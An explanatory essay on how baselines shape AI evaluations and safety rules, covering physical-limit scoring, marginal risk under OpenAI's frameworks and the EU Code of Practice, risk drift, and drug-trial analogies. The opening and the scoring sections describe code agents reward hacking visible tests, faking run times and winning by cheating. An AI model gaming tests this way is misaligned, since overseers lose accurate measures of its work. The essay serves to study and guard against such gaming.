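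Hidden tests help with a different problem, code that does well only on the examples the agent can see. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a separate set of tasks for this purpose across thousands of runs. If an agent's score rises on the visible tasks but not on the hidden ones, it is probably exploiting the visible ones. The separate tasks have to stay hidden, but even then, an agent that receives its score on them after every attempt can gradually learn to exploit them.

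### Scoring against a physical limit

Another option is to replace the reference program with a limit that no agent can change. A processor can do only so many calculations per second and move only so much data. Lin and colleagues estimate the shortest possible running time as the larger of

calculations needed ÷ calculations per second

and

data to be moved ÷ data moved per second.

A chip that does 1,000 trillion calculations per second needs at least 2 milliseconds for a task with 2 trillion calculations. If the task also has to move 8 gigabytes of data at 8,000 gigabytes per second, that takes at least 1 millisecond. The chip can do both at once, so the minimum time is 2 milliseconds. If a program appears to finish in 1 millisecond, the scored party has probably cheated, unless the estimate is wrong.

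The limit also shows how much room for improvement remains. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a program's speedup over the PyTorch reference barely correlated (0.10) with how close it came to the limit. Some programs were ten times faster than the reference but more than ten times slower than the limit.

Their score, however, doesn't remove the baseline completely. If L is the limit, B is the baseline's time and T is the agent's time, the score is

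(B − L) ÷ [(T − L) + (B − L)].

This gives 0.5 for matching the baseline and 1 for reaching the limit. Suppose the limit is 50 milliseconds and the agent's program takes 80. The program scores 0.63 against a baseline of 100 milliseconds and 0.83 against a weaker baseline of 200 milliseconds. Dividing the limit by the agent's time would give 0.63 with either baseline. Lin and colleagues keep their baseline programs private and may replace them with stronger ones in later releases, so scores from different releases may not be comparable.

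A physical limit also catches only impossible results, so an agent that fakes a time slightly above the limit passes the check. The estimate of the limit can be wrong in either direction. Lin and colleagues calculate it from the size of the data, not its contents, so a program that exploits repeated values could beat it without cheating. On other tasks, no real program may be able to get close to the limit, which makes excellent code look mediocre.

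Most tasks, including writing essays and research plans, have no such limit. Forecasting has an equivalent, the score of someone who knows the true probability, but it is available only in simulated worlds.

Agents can also produce the baselines. Lin and colleagues had AI agents compete to write the fastest program for each task and used the winners as baselines. If an agent had won by cheating, every later program written without cheating would have looked slow by comparison. The team therefore requires a person to review any program before it becomes a new baseline.

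## Setting safety requirements relative to an existing model

Some safety rules also measure a new AI model against a baseline. They ask how much danger it adds to what people can already get, which is the model's marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk without it.

The answer depends on what people would use instead. Suppose evaluators give untrained volunteers a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one, and 36% succeed with the new model. The other success rates, also invented, are:

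| What volunteers use instead | Share who succeed | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks only | 5% | 31 points |
| A search engine | 12% | 24 points |
| The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) | 30% | 6 points |
| The developer's last release | 33% | 3 points |

If a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that adds at least 10 points, the new model needs them under the first two baselines but not under the last two. Developers use different baselines, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* lists this as one reason their biological risk evaluations are hard to compare.

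### Baselines with a date

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) fixes some of its baselines in time. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Later AI models therefore can't raise this baseline.

For AI that speeds up AI research, the framework uses the pace of progress in 2024 as its baseline. One sign of the "Critical" threshold is that, for several months, a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If the pace doubled every year, it would reach five times the 2024 pace after about 2.3 years. If the baseline were instead the previous year, the pace would always be twice the baseline and would never reach the threshold.

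OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws, mixes dated and undated baselines. Its lowest tier for biological and similar risks covers models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines. The next tier keeps the comparison with 2021 tools. Public information and search engines improve over time, partly because of AI, so a model could eventually fit both tiers. It would be safer to place such a model in the higher one.

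Dated baselines are harder to test against. Evaluators can't restore the internet of 2021 or find many volunteers who have never learned anything from AI. A dated baseline can also lead to restrictions on a model that adds nothing to what is available today.

### Why compare with what is available

Restricting a model achieves little if people can download an equally dangerous one for free. Evaluators also have limited time, and a marginal test lets them focus on models that can do something new. Comparing models may also be more reliable than estimating one model's risk directly. Nobody knows the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, but evaluators can often tell which of two models is better at a dangerous task.

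Whether something is already "available" is a matter of degree, however. An expert with a large budget may be able to do things that a novice can't. When deciding which risks to track under its framework, OpenAI accounts for this by considering whether the same kind of attacker could use existing tools to produce the same outcome at the same scale and cost.

OpenAI used two comparisons when it decided to release its open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues first tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained it on hacking challenges and, with access to web browsing, on tasks related to creating biological threats.

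The retrained models were less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the High threshold for both biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues report that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

Comparing gpt-oss with o3 gives more protection against gradual increases in capability than comparing it with other open models, because o3 is a fixed threshold, whereas gpt-oss itself became part of the baseline for later open releases. But a model that is less capable than o3 isn't necessarily less risky, since OpenAI can block o3's users or withdraw the model but can't recall copies of gpt-oss.

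### The EU's reference models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The AI Office has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

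The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Developers compare the models separately for each risk, so a model may qualify for biological risk but not for cybersecurity risk.

A safe reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
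- The developer making the comparison knows enough about it. The Code presumes this for the developer's own models, and for other models if the developer has everything a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
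- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, could be expected to increase the risk materially.

Developers must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If the new model qualifies, these duties become lighter:

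| Usual duty | For a qualifying model |
|---|---|
| Have independent experts evaluate the risk | Not required for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Not required for that risk |
| Update the report on a leading model at least every six months | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the model's report, where needed to manage risk | Not required |

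The developer still has to assess the model, apply safeguards, decide whether the risks are acceptable and report serious incidents.

In a talk published as *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos illustrates the provision with a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, repeating all the work for Sonnet would add little. A relative test works well here because the reference model is recent, well understood and at least as capable as Sonnet.

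The provision is weaker when the reference is an older model that qualifies only because of its release date. The law firm BCLP notes that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the act. Until then, a developer could use a reference model that has never been through the Code's full assessment.

The Code also doesn't settle whether a model that benefited from the lighter duties can become the next reference model. A strict reading would rule this out, because the model skipped parts of the full assessment. A looser reading would allow each model to qualify by comparison with the one before.

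### When a competitor's release changes the rules

Another part of the Code lets one developer's release reduce another's duties. A model is exempt from the security commitment, which protects models against theft, if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. But the open model doesn't have to be safe, and the commitment doesn't specify how to compare two models that are better at different things.

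OpenAI's framework includes a clause about competitors too. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It promises to do four things first:

1. confirm that the risks have really changed
2. publicly acknowledge the adjustment
3. assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
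4. keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. Being more protective than a careless competitor is a low bar. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and the competitor's blocked 60%, OpenAI could in principle go down to 61% and still be more protective. The main protection is therefore the assessment of overall risk, which the company makes itself.

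Even an honest assessment can miss risk that several developers create together. Suppose an attacker needs only one unprotected model, and either of two models would do:

| Unprotected models available | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| Only A | 3% |
| Only B | 3% |
| Both | 3% |

With both available, removing either A or B alone would not reduce the risk. Each developer can therefore correctly claim a marginal risk of zero, although the two models together have tripled the risk. Only a comparison with neither model available shows this increase, and a regulator is better placed than either company to make it.

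Marginal tests also give developers a reason to wait for someone else to release a dangerous capability first, because the first developer to release it faces a stricter comparison than those who follow. A developer with no safety rules can therefore make the requirements easier to meet for all the developers that have such rules.

### How small increases add up

A developer can also lower the bar for itself. Suppose each new model may be up to 5% riskier than the last. Ten releases then allow

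1.05¹⁰ = 1.63,

or 63% more risk than the original model, and 15 releases allow more than twice the original risk. A developer that wanted to release the tenth model immediately would fail the test by a wide margin, but it can get there in ten steps and pass every time.

The drift is faster if developers use one another's models as baselines. Five companies that each release four models a year could take 20 steps in that year, which would allow risk to rise by 165%. This is the ratchet effect in reverse, because a riskier model makes the next target easier to meet.

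These figures show what the rule allows and are not a forecast. A more capable model could still be safer than the last one if it had better safeguards. But developers are trying to make each model more capable, so without better safeguards the risk is more likely to rise than fall.

### The same problem in drug trials

Medical researchers have long studied this kind of drift in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by no more than a margin set in advance. Small losses can be worthwhile if the new treatment is cheaper, safer or easier to take. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment can become the standard for the next trial, so that treatments get worse over time.

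Suppose a drug prevents four migraine days a month, and each successor has to keep only half of its predecessor's effect. The next three drugs could prevent two days, one day and half a day. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises this concern about coronary stents and artificial valves when researchers compare each generation only with the one before. In many of the trials it covers, the new treatment had no clear benefit to offset a possible loss of efficacy, and the margins for that loss were often remarkably wide.

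Regulators try to limit the losses. Their guidelines typically call for two margins, one meant to preserve at least half of the standard treatment's effect and one based on the smallest difference that matters clinically, and then use the narrower. That may not be enough. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that the choice of margin does not prevent treatment effects from degrading on average.

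Poor testing makes the problem worse. A test that can't tell good treatments from bad ones will usually fail to show that a new drug works in an ordinary trial, but *Through the looking glass* explains that the same weakness can produce a success in a non-inferiority trial, because the trial finds no difference. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* estimates that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%.

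Comparisons between AI models have the same weakness. If a benchmark is so easy that the old and new models both score 98%, it can't show that the new one is more dangerous. A harder benchmark can't show this either if the developer puts little effort into drawing out the new model's abilities. A developer that claims two models are equally safe should therefore show that its tests can detect a difference, for example by also testing a model already known to be more capable.

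The European medicines regulator suggests adding a placebo group to non-inferiority trials where possible, so that researchers can compare both the new drug and the existing one with no treatment. This is often unethical when a proven treatment exists. It is easier with AI, because evaluators can usually ask a control group to work without a model without harming anyone. A study with three groups, using the new model, the reference model and no AI, would show both the increase from the reference model to the new one and the total increase over no AI.

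### Limiting the drift

*A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine trials, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled results. The equivalent for AI is to keep comparing new models with the same early model, or to add an absolute ceiling. If the original model has a risk of 100 and each comparison allows a 5% increase, the limits after ten releases are:

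| Rule | Highest risk allowed |
|---|---|
| Compare with the previous model | 163 |
| Compare with a reference model replaced after every three releases | 122 |
| Compare with the previous model, with a ceiling of 125 | 125 |
| Always compare with the original model | 105 |

**A fixed starting baseline** gives the tightest limit. The developer must keep the original model working so that evaluators can run new tests on it. The limit may also become too strict if much riskier models are freely available, and developers will then press for a newer baseline.

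**An absolute ceiling** allows some flexibility below it. If the fourth release in the example reaches 121.6, the fifth can be only 2.8% riskier instead of 5%. Reaching the ceiling can trigger stronger safeguards rather than a ban. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The model therefore needed stronger safeguards, regardless of what competitors' models could do.

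A ceiling limits risk only while the company keeps to it, and a company that sets its own ceiling can always move it. The previous month, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that OpenAI was revising the framework that contains this threshold, which could make the rules stricter or looser. The EU Code has a similar weakness. It requires developers to use measurable tiers and a safety margin to judge whether each model's risks are acceptable, but it lets them define the tiers themselves.

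**Expiry dates for reference models** deal with outdated assessments. A model that was safe two years ago may be more dangerous now because people have built better tools around it. But replacing an expired reference with the latest model would restart the drift, and short expiry dates would speed it up. The replacement should therefore have to pass a full assessment of its own, including the ceiling.

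The Code sets no expiry date for a model's status as a reference. If a reference model loses that status, for example because new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or carry out the duties it had skipped. A shorter deadline would make sense for a developer that releases a new model every few weeks.
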